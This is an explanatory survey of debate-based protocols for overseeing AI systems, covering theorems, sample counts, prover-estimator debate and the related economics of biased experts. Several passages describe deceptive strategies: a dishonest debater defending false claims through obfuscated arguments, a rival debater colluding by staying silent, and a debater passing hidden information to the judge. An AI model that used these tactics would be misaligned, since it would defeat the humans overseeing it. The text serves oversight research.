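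Theorem 5.1 uses the halving game. If the last disputed step calls for human judgement, the judge asks a person. Honest debaters only have to run about *T* steps in total, but the judge has to read the memory Alice reports at each halfway point, which takes a long time if the memory is large.

Theorem 5.3 removes that burden with the method from the circuit debate, in which Alice writes out every step and Bob points to an error. Suppose an AI system has drafted a contract with 1,000 passages. The instructions are to ask a person whether each passage is sound, and to reject the contract if any is not. Alice writes down 1,000 answers and concludes that the contract is sound. Bob predicts the answer for each passage, finds that a person would reject passage 617, and names it. The judge then asks a person about that passage. The debate needs only one human judgement, even if the contract has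 a million passages.

Alice's extra computing power doesn't help her here, because Bob has time to check every passage where she could hide the false answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose contracts and laws as their example because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so someone has to check everything.

The paper's definition of cross-examination lets the judge question copies of a debater and read only selected parts of the transcript. The protocol for Theorem 5.3 uses only selective reading. Once Alice has written down an answer, she can't change it when Bob challenges it, so copies aren't needed to hold her to it. This works when Alice has 1,000 answers to write down, but she couldn't write down 2¹⁰⁰ colours.

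The same approach covers problems whose solutions are hard to find. Alice proposes a solution, and the debaters then argue about whether it passes the checks in the instructions. The time limit on the honest debaters applies to checking the solution but not to finding it.

### When people give different answers

Theorem 5.3 assumes that a person's answer to each question is fixed. If three people in four would call a passage sound, Alice hasn't clearly lied whichever answer she writes. Similarly, in the earlier example of 1,000 coin tosses, Bob could not object to any single toss that came up heads. The protocol for Theorem 6.2 solves the problem by making Alice state a probability and then preventing her from controlling the random choice.

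Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions say to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, which is a matter of judgement. For each study, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice states how likely a person is to say that the study has a clear flaw. Suppose she says 3/4.
2. Alice asks a copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of Alice for another.
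3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43.
4. Since 0.43 is less than 3/4, Alice records that the study has a flaw, and she leaves it out.
5. If Bob thinks that 3/4 is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then asks many people about the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

If Bob never stops the debate, the final recorded answer is the verdict. Each copy chooses its number without seeing the other's, so the result in step 3 is random as long as one debater is honest. A dishonest Alice can misstate a probability but can't choose the outcome.

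She could still misstate every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect. Over a long debate, these errors could add up and reverse the verdict. Theorem 6.2 therefore requires the instructions to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than *K*δ.

To see what affects *K*, consider a contract with 100 passages, each of which everyone considers sound. If every passage must pass, lowering the approval rate for each from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance that the whole contract passes to about 90.5%. This drop is almost 100 times as large as the drop for each passage, and *K* is 100. If only a majority must pass, the same change in approval rates makes practically no difference, and *K* is below 2. For any instructions, *K* is at most proportional to *T*.

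The judge's test has to be strict enough to keep the total error small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set *d* to 150*K*, rounded up, and Alice loses if her stated probability differs from the share the judge finds by 1/(4*d*) or more. With this choice, undetected errors can change the chance of a "yes" by less than 1/150. If the instructions lead to "yes" with probability at least 2/3, an honest Alice wins with probability at least

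(2/3 − 1/150) × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.63.

The two factors of 0.98 allow for bad luck in the judge's sample and in Alice's estimates. A majority vote over about 130 separate debates would raise a 60% chance of the right verdict to about 99%.

### Twenty million human judgements

The number of people the judge asks does not depend on *T*, but it is very large. The published protocol takes

*r* = 192*d*² log 100

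samples, and the probability bound in the proof shows that the logarithm is natural. If the instructions are to ask one question and repeat the answer, *K* is 1 and *d* is 150. Then *r* is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million human judgements. For the contract in which all 100 passages must pass, *K* is 100 and *r* is about 199 billion.

The judge needs so many samples because he must detect an error of 1/600, such as the difference between 75% and 75.2%. A loose step in the proof also inflates the number. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, gives the same confidence with a sixth of the samples, or about 3.3 million. The judge needs these samples only if Bob stops the debate, and only for the question Bob disputes. Still, Theorem 6.2 saves human effort only when *K*² is much smaller than *T*, and with these constants *T* has to be enormous.

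Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved Theorem 6.2 in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean version counts each participant's oracle queries separately, takes random numbers from an outside source instead of having the debaters produce them together, and uses different constants. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants, so the figure of 20 million applies only to the protocol as published. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, repeat the published constants and show that a debater can pass hidden information to the judge in a debate that ends with a correct verdict.

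The honest debaters must also predict human judgement very precisely. When *K* is 1, the proof requires Alice's estimate of what people would say to be within 1/1,200 of the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume AI systems know too much about human judgement, and they leave open whether approximate knowledge would be enough. Asking more people doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake, because the protocol treats the majority's answer as the standard.

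### Why a single debater falls short

A theorem that Shamir proved in 1992 seems to make Bob unnecessary. Under this theorem, a single debater can convince a judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, and has almost no chance of convincing the judge of a wrong one. The judge runs in polynomial time and chooses some questions at random. Complexity theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for "interactive proof".

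The proof turns logic into algebra. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes the product *xy*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. The formula also has a value when *x* is 7, where the original statement has no meaning. Two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points. A debater who misstates a polynomial is therefore wrong at almost every point, and the judge can expose the lie by testing a random one.

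This method requires a formula for every step, and human judgement has none. Someone who can judge whether a passage is sound still can't say what the verdict would be if the passage's third bit were 7 instead of 0 or 1.

A different proof would not help, because the theorem is false for some oracles. Suppose the instructions are to ask a person about every 100-bit passage and to answer "yes" only if the person approves them all. This takes little memory, so it is a PSPACE problem with an oracle. Suppose also that a single debater can convince the judge when the person approves everything. Now suppose the person rejects one passage, chosen at random. The debater can behave as before, and the judge will notice only by asking about that passage. If the judge asks 1,000 questions, the chance of this is about one in 10²⁷. With two debaters, Bob could tell the judge which passage the person rejects.

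A result *relativises* if it holds for every oracle. The debate theorem for PSPACE relativises but IP = PSPACE does not, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues make two debaters compete. The same contrast holds for NEXP. MIP = NEXP shows that a judge can decide all of NEXP by questioning separated debaters who are all on the same side, but Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that this theorem doesn't relativise. The colouring game relativises because Bob can find the bad pair whatever oracle determines which points are joined.

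The problem also arises at an ordinary scale. If one of a contract's 1,000 passages is bad, a judge who asks about 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol with a single debater can verify every computation that uses an oracle with much less computing than running it would take.

### Spot checks without a rival

That proof leaves room for protocols that cover only some computations, and researchers published several in 2026. *How to Avoid Debate*, from July, argues for such protocols because debate assumes two equally able AI systems with the right incentives, one of them truthful. The objection about equal ability does not apply to doubly-efficient debate, where an honest Bob needs only enough time to follow the instructions himself. The one about truthfulness is more serious. If both systems want the contract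 approved, Bob can keep quiet about passage 617. The zero-sum reward gives him a reason to speak up, but it works only if training has taught him to respond to it.

The July protocols apply to *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a computation uses 1,000 answers from the oracle, and changing up to 5% of them would never change the result. If Alice reports a false result, more than 50 of the answers she relied on must be false. If the judge checks 90 of the 1,000 answers at random, the chance of missing every false one is below 1%.

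The hard part is stopping Alice from making up answers after she learns which ones the judge will check. In one of the July protocols, she first sends checksums, short summaries of all her answers, and then has to prove that what she says later fits them. When later questions depend on earlier answers, she has to repeat this for each layer of questions. Another version uses cryptography and is safe only against liars who can't break it. It needs a number of human judgements proportional to 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the fraction of wrong answers the computation can tolerate.

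Guan and colleagues get the same number of human judgements by a method close to cross-examination. The judge saves the AI system's state just after it has worked out its answers, asks about one answer, and then restores the saved state before asking about the next. The system can't adapt to the other questions because it has no memory of them. The method needs no cryptography, and even a system with unlimited computing power can't cheat, as long as it has no outside storage that keeps its contents when the state is restored.

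They tested this with the judge from Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, a classifier that is given six pixels. The largest computation would have queried the classifier 2²⁶ times, or about 67 million. The checker queried it about 76 times, with about a one in a trillion chance of error. Checking took an eighth as long as running that computation directly, but it was slower for computations with fewer than about seven million queries. The computations must have been very robust, however, because 76 random checks give so small an error only if more than about 30% of the answers behind any false result are wrong.

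Spot checks also have to be unpredictable, because a liar who knows which answers the judge will check can put the false ones elsewhere. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (November 2026) establishes a limit on public checks that use no randomness, even for robust computations.

Requiring robustness rules out some of the cases people wanted debate for. *How to Avoid Debate* also uses the legal contract as its example, but a contract that one bad passage can ruin is not robust. The paper suggests making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against a careless rater, but it doesn't help the judge find a bad passage. With five raters for each of 1,000 passages, changing three answers out of 5,000 can still reverse the result. Three in 5,000 is a smaller fraction than one in 1,000, so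 the judge would need even more checks than before.

*How to Avoid Debate* also covers computations that need not be robust but whose oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. The algebra behind IP = PSPACE then works again, and the judge needs only one query. One can extend any database to such a polynomial, but the judge then needs a trusted source for the polynomial's values at points outside the database, and each of these values can depend on every entry. Human judgement is a harder case. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* expresses doubt that the algebraic methods can be adapted to it, since one would more or less have to read the code behind a person's judgement.

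### Debates in which Bob only draws lots

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, shows that in some debates Bob can do his job without knowing the answer. Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a topic support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. Bob picks a paper at random from those she counted, and has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking one she counted wrongly. If it takes further argument to settle whether that paper supports the claim, Alice breaks that question down in the same way and Bob picks again.

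Bob needs to know how the parts of Alice's argument fit together, but not which parts are false. A judge with enough time could draw the lots instead of Bob, leaving Alice as the only debater. The paper treats Bob and the judge as a single checker when it proves that its protocol is close to the best possible. It also notes that the robust computations of *How to Avoid Debate* meet a special case of its condition at each step, though neither framework covers everything in the other.

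Such sampling fails when one error can change the conclusion. If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, being wrong about one of them would cost her the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. The October protocol lets him reject such an argument as too sensitive. This is reasonable for a review of many papers, where nobody should trust a conclusion that rests on one doubtful judgement. It would be a poor reason to reject an argument about a contract, because the person signing still needs to know whether passage 617 is sound.

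Under the paper's lower bound, no checker can do much better by consulting the oracle, even with an honest Bob's help. The bound counts Bob's questions to the oracle as well as the checker's, so it is consistent with Theorem 5.3, where one human judgement is enough. In the contract debate, Bob predicts human judgement 1,000 times so that the judge has to ask only one person. A rival is useful when someone must search the whole argument for a rare error and the judge lacks the resources to do it.

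Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, describe a way to check even fragile computations without a rival. The source of each answer attaches a digital signature that nobody else can forge, and the AI system then proves that it holds signed answers leading to the reported result. Checking a signature is an ordinary computation with known code, so standard cryptographic proofs apply and the judge does not have to ask the questions again. This suits a database or a laboratory that can sign its results automatically. It helps much less with the contract, because a person would have to read all 1,000 passages and sign a judgement on each, and the AI system's predictions of those judgements are unsigned.

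## Debate when neither side can find the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate protects the honest debater by making Alice write out every step of her argument, which works only if the argument is short enough. In a longer argument, she has to summarize large parts as single claims, as she did when she counted primes, and Bob has to know which claim is false. He may be certain that one is false without knowing which.

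*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and illustrated it with factoring. Suppose someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and asks whether the result is prime. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that it isn't, so both debaters know the answer. But the test doesn't reveal a factor, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find one.

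Alice says that the number is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, because the smaller of the number's two prime factors lies in that range, but neither debater knows which claim it is. If Bob could always identify the false claim, he could factor the number, since each round of splitting would give him about one more digit of the smaller prime.

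Alice's opponent can only guess, with a one in ten chance of picking the false claim. If Alice splits that claim into ten again, his chance of picking the false one both times is one in a hundred. Once he has picked a true claim, Alice can defend it honestly to the end and win.

If the judge sided with Bob whenever he insisted that there was a mistake somewhere, a dishonest debater could win by insisting on the same thing. Bob's own case rests on a long proof that the Miller–Rabin test works, and Alice can reply that this proof must contain a mistake, although she can't say where. Either way, the judge sees a long argument in which almost every step anyone checks is right. Barnes and Christiano don't think factoring itself would fool a judge, because Bob might be able to explain why a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They worry about arguments where the difference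 is harder to explain.

The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which would let Bob factor the number. Without that assumption, a refutation still exists, but Bob can't find it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a polynomial-time judge can check using random choices. NP is the same except that the judge can't make random choices, so a debate would achieve little more than a single debater with a written proof.

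### False arguments about physics

The same team ran into this problem in its debates between people. As far as the team could tell, a debater could defend a wrong answer to each physics question it had been studying by using an argument whose flaw was very hard to find.

The recipe is to rest each claim on another that nobody in the debate can settle. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". (In logic, "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false.) If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Exactly one of the two is false, and Bob can only guess which. Alice can defend both the same way, using further claims. After ten rounds she has made 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false.

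Honest arguments about the same questions looked much the same. The team partly wrote out two of them, and each had about 30 claims before it was half complete. On the simplest claims, the two sides' probabilities never differed by more than about four percentage points. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask. All this evidence comes from arguments the team built itself, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

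They concluded that we can trust a large argument only if random checks would find its flaws. For that, the argument must be fairly small, or it must take many mistakes to overturn it. The later protocols build on arguments of the second kind.

### Making Alice point to the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims as before. Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find a false one. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. She is rewarded if she is right and penalized if she is wrong.

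In the factoring debate, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and she gains the difference, 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average reward is zero, as it would be if she said "too high". To do better, she would have to know something about where the factor lies.

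Bob's probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. If he treated the ten claims as independent, all of them would be true 35% of the time, which contradicts his certainty that the number isn't prime. The protocol therefore lets him make each probability depend on the answers before it. If the first nine ranges contain no factor, he says the tenth certainly does.

The full scoring rule has several payments, with larger stakes in later rounds. In the simplest version Alice splits the claim once, and the stakes grow fourfold each time:

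1. Bob states how likely the main claim is to be true. The judge draws "true" or "false" at random with that probability, and Alice earns 1/16 if the result matches her answer.
2. Alice splits the claim, and Bob gives his probabilities for the subclaims. The judge draws a full set of answers from them and works out what they imply for the main claim, counting 1 for true and 0 for false. Alice earns a quarter of the difference between this result and Bob's first probability if she correctly said whether that probability was too low or too high. Otherwise she loses the same amount.
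3. Alice picks a subclaim, and the judge decides whether it is true. She earns or loses the whole difference between that decision and Bob's probability, in the same way.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. To see why he should be honest when she is, suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a topic support it. Alice correctly says that 66 do. If Bob is honest, he agrees, and Alice earns 1/16.

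Suppose instead that Bob says the claim is certainly false. Alice gets nothing in step 1. If he is honest about the papers, they imply that the claim is true, and she earns 1/4 in step 2. To prevent this, he has to give probabilities under which the majority always fails, so in every draw at least 17 of her 66 papers must not support the claim. His probability for at least one of them is then wrong by at least 17/66, or about 0.26, and Alice can earn that much in step 3. Mixing the two approaches doesn't help him, because she still earns at least 1/4.

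### Arguments that break too easily

Bob loses here because small changes to his probability for each paper can't change the conclusion much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if changing the probability of every subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. For the 66 papers, ρ is 66/17, or just under 4.

A contrasting case is a correct proof with 100 steps, all of which have to be right. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong, with each equally likely. If that were true, the proof would certainly fail, yet his probability for each step is off by only 0.01. Alice earns nothing in the first two payments and 0.01 in the third, which is much less than 1/16. For this argument ρ is 100.

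Instability makes the protocol less useful, because Alice may know the truth but have only a delicate argument for it. Safety is unaffected, since Bob's defence against a lying Alice never relies on stability. In the factoring debate, that defence worked as long as she couldn't tell where the false claim was. Bob's probabilities can look the same whether Alice's delicate argument is correct or has a flaw nobody can find, so the protocol has to reject the argument in either case.

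### What the theorems guarantee

In general, Alice splits claims *d* times, into *w* subclaims each time, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ. Theorem 6.1, in its corrected form, has two parts:

- Completeness: if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by telling the truth. This holds even against a Bob with unlimited computing time.
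- Soundness: whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward below *P*/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here *P* is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more.

Bob's reply is a circuit of size

O(*w* · 2³ʷ · *n* · *d*²/η²),

where *n* is the length of the question and each gate may run Alice's strategy once. If *w* is fixed, Bob needs only a polynomial factor more computing than Alice. But the cost grows exponentially with *w*, because he keeps a separate probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. With ten subclaims, 2³ʷ is about a billion, and with 99 papers it has 90 digits. The guarantee is therefore affordable only if Alice splits each claim into a handful of parts. Precision is expensive too, as halving η makes the circuit four times larger.

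The proof constructs this reply by correcting Bob's probabilities step by step. He starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice's strategy could detect a difference between his probabilities and the truth, he adjusts the probabilities to reduce that difference. This method is called online gradient descent, and a standard result about it limits how many adjustments he needs. At the end, Alice can't tell his probabilities from the truth well enough to gain from their errors.

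As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, nobody could run this procedure, because each shift requires knowing the right answers. Their proof shows that a reasonably small Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

Theorem 6.2 limits how often Alice can be wrong in equilibrium. Bob's reply depends on Alice's strategy, so she has to commit first, which makes this a Stackelberg equilibrium. Suppose the conditions for completeness hold on all but a tiny fraction of questions, so that an honest Alice earns at least (1 − 2ε)/ρᵈ⁺¹. An Alice who is wrong on a fraction γ of the questions earns at most (1 − γ)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. If η is ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ and both players earn within η of the most they could, then γ must be less than 5ε, so when ε is 1%, Alice is wrong on fewer than 5% of the questions.

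The exceptions have to be very rare because Alice can lose nearly 1 in a single bad debate but gains only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ from an honest win. The small reward also makes training slow. It takes on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, though this can still be far fewer than the *w*ᵈ debates needed if Bob picked subclaims at random from a delicate argument.

### The mistake in the first version

The main theorem of the 2025 version was wrong because its definition of stability limited how far Bob could shift the *conditional* probability of each subclaim, meaning its probability given the answers to the earlier ones. The corrected definition limits the shift in the *marginal* probability, the overall chance that the subclaim is true. Chen, Li and Xun found and repaired the error and are now co-authors of the paper.

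The two definitions differ when Bob assumes that mistakes come in groups. Suppose all 66 of Alice's papers support her claim. Bob could say that 17 of them, chosen at random, are wrong together about 4% of the time. Under his assumption, each paper is wrong only 1% of the time, so his marginal probabilities are almost right, but the majority fails 4% of the time.

The first definition did not allow for this possibility. If every conditional probability has to be within 1% of the truth, mistakes can't come in groups, and the chance that 17 of the 66 papers are wrong is practically zero. This made the argument look far more stable than it was.

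Before the repair, the theorem required arguments in which errors shrink by half at each level (ρ = 1/2). Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever the subclaims can affect the conclusion at all, so the new theorem allows errors to grow, and honest debaters receive smaller rewards in deeper debates. The bound on Bob's computation also rose from a multiple of 2²ʷ to a multiple of 2³ʷ.

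### Checking one paper in 99

The corrected paper also shows that ρ equals the *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity that complexity theorists had already studied. It can be understood through a game in which a liar must choose a set of false answers that changes the conclusion, and Bob may look at one answer. If both play optimally, Bob finds a false answer with probability 1/ρ.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* turns this game into the October 2026 protocol, which doesn't need Bob's probabilities at all:

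1. Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Her answers have to imply the claim.
2. Bob calculates ρ for her argument. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, using his best strategy in the hide-and-seek game, and Alice has to split that one.
4. After the last split, the judge decides whether Alice's answer to the remaining subclaim is right.

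When the question is whether a majority of papers support the claim, Bob's best strategy is to pick uniformly at random from the papers Alice says support it. As before, if she says two-thirds of the papers do, he has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a lie. The table gives the exact figures for 99 papers.

| Papers Alice counts in favour | Fewest she can be wrong about if the claim is false | Bob's chance of picking one of those | ρ | ρ³ |
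|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 50.5% | 1.98 | 8 |
| 66 | 17 | 25.8% | 3.88 | 59 |
| 55 | 6 | 10.9% | 9.17 | 770 |
| 50 | 1 | 2.0% | 50 | 125,000 |

The last column matters when the debate continues. Suppose a paper supports the claim if a majority of its 99 findings are true, and each finding is true if a majority of its 99 observations are. Three levels of splitting then produce 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is at most 4 at every level, a lie at the top leads Bob to a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64.

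The same reasoning applies at each level. If the claim under discussion is false but Alice's answers imply it, her false answers must be enough to change the conclusion. Bob therefore picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ, in which case the next claim is also false.

One run of the debate will usually miss the lie, but the judge can repeat the debate. Sixty-four runs catch a lying Alice about 63% of the time, and 293 runs catch her 99% of the time. Each run needs one human judgement, so 293 runs need 293 judgements instead of 970,299. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every run.

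If she had a majority of only 50 out of 99 at every level, the same confidence would take about 576,000 runs. It would be quicker to check all 125,000 bottom claims she relies on, any of which could overturn her conclusion if it were wrong. With a limit of 4, Bob would reject the argument.

### How few questions are enough

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that a checker who can learn human judgements only by asking for them, and who is right with probability at least 1 − ε, must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 1% chance of error, the bound is 63 questions, compared with the protocol's 293. Both numbers grow in proportion to ρᵈ, so the protocol is within a constant factor of the best possible. The bound holds for each argument separately, not only for the hardest ones.

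To see why, suppose that Alice's claim is true and that the checker asks *m* questions. There is always a set of bottom claims whose answers, if changed, would make the main claim false, and the checker looks at at least one of them with probability at most *m*/ρᵈ. If it looks at none of them, it gets the same answers whether the main claim is true or false.

In this argument, human judgement is a black box, so any answer could change while the others stay the same. Real judgements have more structure. Someone who distrusts one small trial because it had no control group will probably distrust the next one for the same reason. All earlier debate theory also uses the black-box model, and the paper concludes that debate can't cover more problems of this kind unless that model is relaxed. It leaves open which weaker assumption would help. It also raises the possibility of using Bob's own ability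 to solve the problems Alice can solve, which the October protocol ignores.

### From average questions to every question

The October protocol also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. It makes honesty a dominant strategy instead of only a Stackelberg equilibrium, and its result holds for every question, not only on average over many questions.

In the October protocol, Bob picks at random against every Alice, so knowing more than he does doesn't help her hide a lie. This removes a condition that Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) discuss with readers of *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the two must have the same heuristics, as they would if they were copies of one model. A stronger or very different model playing Alice could find arguments that Bob couldn't handle.

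Whether a guarantee holds on average or for every question matters to anyone relying on a trained system. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant trained with prover-estimator debate is safe. The argument allows the system to be wrong on a small share of questions, so it covers only settings where a few mistakes can't do much damage. Because the guarantee is only an average, those mistakes could fall on the most important questions. A guarantee for every question would remove this worry, provided that training produced debaters who play well.

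There is little evidence on training so far. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with one to eight billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages, with a stronger model as the judge. Neither side learned reliably. In the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and Alice's rewards were mostly negative. In a sample debate after training, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim she was defending, and Bob gave nearly all of them a probability close to one half.

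Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. Their debates were shallow, and they didn't measure obfuscation. The small models they used struggled to split a claim sensibly, so we can't tell from the experiment whether much more capable models would learn to play the game. It does show that a reward with the right equilibrium isn't enough to make debaters reach it.

### True arguments that are still out of reach

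In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it solved her original examples. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can easily avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then reject many true ones. The hard part is accepting honest arguments that look obfuscated.

The proof that the Miller–Rabin test works is such an argument. Every step matters, so neither protocol can check it with fewer judgements than going through the steps would take. Yet mathematicians can trust it, because their concepts let them tell quickly whether a step is right. If there were a mistake, they would know where to look, whereas nobody knows where to look for a factor. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can tell these two situations apart. The black-box model can't capture this difference because it describes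 only how an argument depends on its steps, not how easily the debaters could spot a bad step.

She also hopes the problem is rare in practice, because there may be a short, stable argument for most things the debaters know. She thinks the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she mentions a counterexample from Christiano, unsupervised translation, in which a model that has learned a language from patterns in text may translate a sentence correctly without having any short argument for the translation.

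Brown-Cohen and Irving consider it an open question how often people can find enough independent evidence, and whether a judge can tell that it is independent. Three papers that analyse the same faulty dataset look like three independent pieces of evidence, but one mistake can overturn all of them.

The problem may be avoidable in mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and keep debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This would solve the problem for the Miller–Rabin proof but not for the contract, where only a person can judge whether each passage is sound.

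## Two biased experts reporting on one number

In every debate protocol so far, the judge finally checks something, even if it is only one paper or one passage of a contract. The decision-maker in the economic models cannot check anything, but she can compare experts' reports if she consults two of them.

Suppose she is setting the budget from the earlier example, a number from 0 to 1, and asks an architect as well as the engineer. Both know the right budget, but the engineer wants 0.05 more and the architect wants 0.10 more. Each writes down a figure without seeing the other's, and she adopts the lower one.

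If the right budget is 0.40 and the architect says so, the engineer can lie in either direction:

- He can report more, say 0.45. The lower report is still 0.40, so nothing changes.
- He can report less, say 0.35. She then sets the budget at 0.35, which is further from the 0.45 he wants.

The same goes for the architect when the engineer is honest. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and she learns the right budget exactly. The rule is also best for her if she believes the lower report whenever the two differ. The reports never differ in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not restrict what she believes when they do.

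Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019, *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*) credit the lower-report rule to Krishna and Morgan (2001, *A Model of Expertise*). The rule works no matter how large the two biases are, whereas a single expert conveys nothing once his bias reaches 1/4.

But the experts have only weak reasons to be honest. The engineer loses nothing by reporting 0.45, and he gains if the architect exaggerates too. If both report 0.45, that becomes the budget, which both prefer to 0.40. Battaglini points out in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (1999 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 2002) that two experts who meet beforehand could agree to do this. Neither would then have a reason to break the agreement, since raising his report would change nothing and lowering it would shrink the budget.

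### When the experts pull in opposite directions

If a treasurer replaces the architect, the engineer wants a budget *b* above the right one and the treasurer wants a budget *b* below it. The lower-report rule then fails because the treasurer would understate the right budget. The decision-maker must respond to conflicting reports in a way that gives neither expert a reason to lie.

Suppose the engineer reports *x* and the treasurer reports a different figure *y*. If *y* is right, the engineer lied. He wanted *y* + *b*, so he gains from any budget between *y* and *y* + 2*b*. If *x* is right, the treasurer lied, and he gains from any budget between *x* − 2*b* and *x*. She can't tell which of them lied, so she needs a budget outside both intervals. This is the test behind Battaglini's Proposition 1, under which a fully revealing equilibrium exists exactly when, for every pair of conflicting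 reports, there is an action that neither possible liar would prefer to the action she would take if he told the truth.

If the engineer's figure is the lower one, each expert has reported against his own interest, and the midpoint of the two reports passes the test. The hard case is when the engineer's figure is higher. A budget of 0 always deters the engineer, and it deters the treasurer if *x* is at least 2*b*. A budget of 1 always deters the treasurer, and it deters the engineer if *y* is at most 1 − 2*b*. Both punishments fail only when

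1 − 2*b* < *y* < *x* < 2*b*,

and such reports exist only if *b* is greater than 1/4. No intermediate budget can help in that case, because it would have to fit between the two intervals, and the reports would then have to be at least 4*b* apart, which is more than the whole range. Full revelation is therefore possible exactly when *b* is at most 1/4.

For biases up to 1/4, the following rule works. It is Battaglini's own example, restated for budgets between 0 and 1.

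| Reports | Budget she sets |
|---|---|
| The two agree | The reported figure |
| Engineer lower than treasurer | Halfway between them |
| Engineer higher, and his figure is 2*b* or more | 0 |
| Engineer higher, and his figure is below 2*b* | 1 |

With a bias of 0.2 and a right budget of 0.50, the engineer wants 0.70. If he reports 0.60, he gets a budget of 0, and his loss rises from 0.04 to 0.49. The last row covers low figures. If the right budget is 0.30, the treasurer wants 0.10 and would gain by provoking a conflict that led to a budget of 0, so she has to threaten him with a budget of 1 instead.

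At a bias of 0.3, the rule fails. Suppose the engineer reports 0.55 and the treasurer 0.45. If 0.45 is right, the engineer prefers every higher budget to it. If 0.55 is right, the treasurer prefers every lower budget. Any budget she chooses therefore rewards one of the possible liars. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that when full revelation fails, every equilibrium leaves a substantial error over some range of states. By their argument, every equilibrium at this bias misses the right budget by at least 0.05 when it is 0.45, when it is 0.55, or both.

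In general, full revelation requires that two opposed biases add up to no more than half the length of the range. The limit arises because the decision maker has less room to punish the experts near the ends of the range. If budgets could range from 0 to 2, two equal and opposite biases could each be as large as 1/2. Ambrus and Takahashi note that the limit doesn't depend on how likely each state is.

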